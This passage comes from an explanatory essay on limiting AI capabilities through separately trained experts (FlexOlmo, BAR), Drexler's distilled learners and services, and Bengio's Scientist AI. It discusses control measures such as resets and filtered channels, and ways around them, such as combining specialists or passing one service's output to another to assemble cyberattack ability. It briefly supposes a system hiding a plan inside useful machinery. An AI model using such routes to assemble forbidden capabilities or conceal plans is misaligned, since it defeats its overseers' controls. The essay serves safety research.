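| Code specialist | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
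| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

With the same amount of computation, separate training did about as well as joint training. With the same data, joint training was 3.7 points better but used twice as much computation. The disadvantage of separate training is therefore small at this size, and most of it may come from the difference in computation.

In a larger version with eight experts, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. Removing an expert also ensures that its private data no longer affects the model, which no unlearning method can guarantee.

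But the guarantee about data does not extend to skills. Further training on mathematics alone raised the public model's programming score from 1.0 to 18.1, not far below the code specialist's 22.4. This could be because many mathematical texts contain short programs, or because practice in mathematics helps with programming. A developer who kept the mathematics expert and left out the code expert might therefore still get a system that can program.

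FlexOlmo's experts also aren't narrow in the way that AlphaFold is. Each one starts as a copy of a general public model and is then trained on only a twentieth as many tokens as that model had already seen. All the experts use the public model's attention layers. Leaving out an expert can't remove any knowledge in the public model.

### Skills that need changes to the shared model

FlexOlmo was only a base model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training with a method called BAR. They started with a 7-billion-weight assistant and trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts went through further pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts had only the fine-tuning.

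Freezing the shared layers no longer worked. The tool-use expert had to learn new special tokens, and it scored 20.3 on tool use when the shared input and output layers were frozen, about the same as with no training. It scored 46.4 when those layers could change. Reinforcement learning required changes to the attention layers too. BAR therefore lets each expert change more of the shared weights at each stage, and averages the resulting versions. It then trains a router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

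The model assembled with BAR scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything. The assembled model scored about the same in mathematics (56.2 against 55.9) but much lower in code (49.9 against 59.6). It did slightly better on safety tests, perhaps because later training in mathematics and code couldn't erode what its safety expert had learned. Averaging whole specialists after the same stages of training produced a nearly useless model that scored 6.5.

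The parts were fairly independent once assembled. Replacing the code expert with one trained on better data raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other score changed by more than two points. However, running the system takes more compute because it needs at least four of its five experts at a time. With three, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5.

Each expert also needed broad data. Fine-tuning the mathematics expert only on mathematical examples cut its conversation score to 15.7, from 48.9 for the original assistant. Adding general examples raised its conversation score to 40.9 and its mathematics score from 33.6 to 41.9. The code expert's programming score was about the same with or without the general examples.

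Removing a capability is more complicated with BAR than with FlexOlmo. The averaged attention layers contain some of what the mathematics and code experts learned in reinforcement learning. Someone who deletes the code expert would also have to average the shared layers again without that expert's version of them, and the other experts might still know some programming. With only its mathematics expert, the assistant scored 20.2 on code, up from 11.8 originally.

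FlexOlmo and BAR show that developers can assemble useful models from separately trained parts at a modest cost. Their models are much smaller than frontier models, and both teams chose broad subjects that are easy to label. Neither team tried to build an expert in repairing security flaws that contained no knowledge of how to exploit them. The developer would still have to choose that expert's training data, the same problem that makes filtering hard.

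### Drexler's distilled learners

Other researchers have proposed bounded systems for AI far more capable than people. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) suggests separating the ability to learn from knowledge. The proposal assumes developers already have an AI system that can improve other AI systems, but they can't see what it knows or plans. They ask it to write the most compact system that can still learn a range of subjects when taught. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can describe something.

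Such a learner would lose its vocabulary, for example, because words take up a lot of space and are easy to teach again. It couldn't work them out by itself, since logic alone can't produce the Chinese word for "apple". It would lose most of biology for the same reason. Detailed plans about the outside world also take up space, so Drexler expects the compression to remove them. If the original system had hidden a plan inside useful machinery, the rewriting could replace that machinery with something simpler, even if nobody understood what it had discarded.

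The developers would then teach each copy of the learner one specialty and record everything they taught it. They could reset each specialist after every task to keep it from accumulating knowledge, and connect the specialists through fixed channels. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one specialist talks to the customer, another turns the request into a physical specification, and others generate and test designs. The specialists that design the product never need to learn about people or politics.

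Nobody can test the full proposal without the kind of AI it assumes. The closest evidence is the edit by Merullo and colleagues, which removed most of a model's memorised text but kept its logical reasoning, though the edited model was still far from an empty learner.

The proposal looks more promising for excluding biological weapons capabilities than for excluding cyberattack capabilities. Drexler expects the distilled learner to keep some knowledge of the formal sciences, including mathematics and computer science. Developers could withhold the details of particular products and their known flaws, but a very capable learner might still work out general methods of attack from how computers operate, just as it could derive a theorem that nobody had taught it.

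### Services, scientists and domain experts

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler applied similar ideas to the whole AI industry. He argued that general capability could come from a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones, without any single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. Each service would perform a bounded task for a customer. Because the collection could cover every subject, this design would limit what each service does more than what people could achieve with all of them.

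In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed limiting an AI's behaviour instead of its knowledge. Their Scientist AI would need to know a great deal, as a good scientist does, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It would form theories that explain observations and use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The theorems on world models do not rule out such a system, but someone could add a search for plans, for instance with a program that generates thousands of attacks and asks the Scientist AI which is most likely to work.

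Microsoft's proposal comes closest to a system with only chosen capabilities. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced in November 2025 that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", which would tend to be domain-specific and have limited autonomy. Medicine was one of his main examples. The proposal does not solve the problem of separating wanted capabilities from unwanted ones. If the company makes its medical system by fine-tuning a general model, the system may keep the general model's other abilities even if it is used only for medicine.

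### Whether agents outcompete tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that act (agents) will outcompete those that only answer questions (tools). A tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it, so an agent is faster and cheaper. An agent can also become more capable, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and when to spend more computation on a problem.

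Drexler replies that a collection of services can provide the same value, since a service may carry out a long and complicated task without having goals beyond it. Bengio and colleagues make the more limited argument that a Scientist AI would be useful even if agents dominated the market, because it could check agents' proposed actions and block the risky ones.

Companies have mostly done what Gwern predicted. They sell agents such as Claude Code, and the strongest of these run on general models. This is good evidence about what customers want, but it doesn't show that bounded systems couldn't do the same work, because companies haven't spent comparable sums on them.

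### Whether a system can avoid a topic

In a published 2021 discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected any first workable solution to alignment to consist mostly of keeping a system from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would find a solution.

One difficulty is that topics are connected, as repairs and attacks are. Another is that solving hard problems in a permitted subject improves general methods of thinking, which also work on forbidden subjects. A developer also has to specify what the system mustn't think about, which may require some representation of the forbidden topic.

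Experiments provide evidence on all three difficulties, though only in systems far weaker than those Yudkowsky had in mind. Filtering largely avoids the last one, because a separate classifier recognises the unwanted text instead of the main model. Filtered models also scored close to chance in medicine while staying good at distant subjects, so connections between topics don't always prevent filtering from working. There is more evidence that general thinking transfers, including the programming gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics and Opus 5's skill at exploits.

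In reply, Drexler proposes controlling what each specialist knows, what form its answers take and whether it remembers earlier tasks. He concedes that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from ordinary knowledge of the world. A specialist in aircraft design that receives only physical specifications would be easier to confine than an assistant that reads whatever its users send.

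### What joined parts can do

Drexler also accepts that people could build a dangerous system from safe components. One specialist might find flaws in software, a second write programs and a third plan long projects. None of them could carry out a cyberattack alone, but together they might. Drexler proposes fixed channels between specialists and filters on what passes through them, but admits that these measures can't guarantee safety. Circuit design and strategic planning both involve working out steps towards a goal, so they can't be sharply distinguished.

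FlexOlmo is a mild example of a system that outperforms each of its parts. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.4 and the three specialists scored between 38.7 and 63.8, but the assembled model scored 71.0. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best part scored 27.1 and the assembled model scored 30.8. Some of the gain may come from using more weights for each token. Still, a developer who had tested only the parts would have underestimated the system.

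Neither FlexOlmo nor BAR tested whether a dangerous skill can arise this way. To find out, researchers could measure a skill such as building exploits in each expert alone, in every combination, and in a single model of the same size trained on the same data. Even a good result would cover only the combinations the developer planned. A customer with access to two separate services can pass the output of one to the other, and a filter between the developer's own specialists would not screen that exchange.
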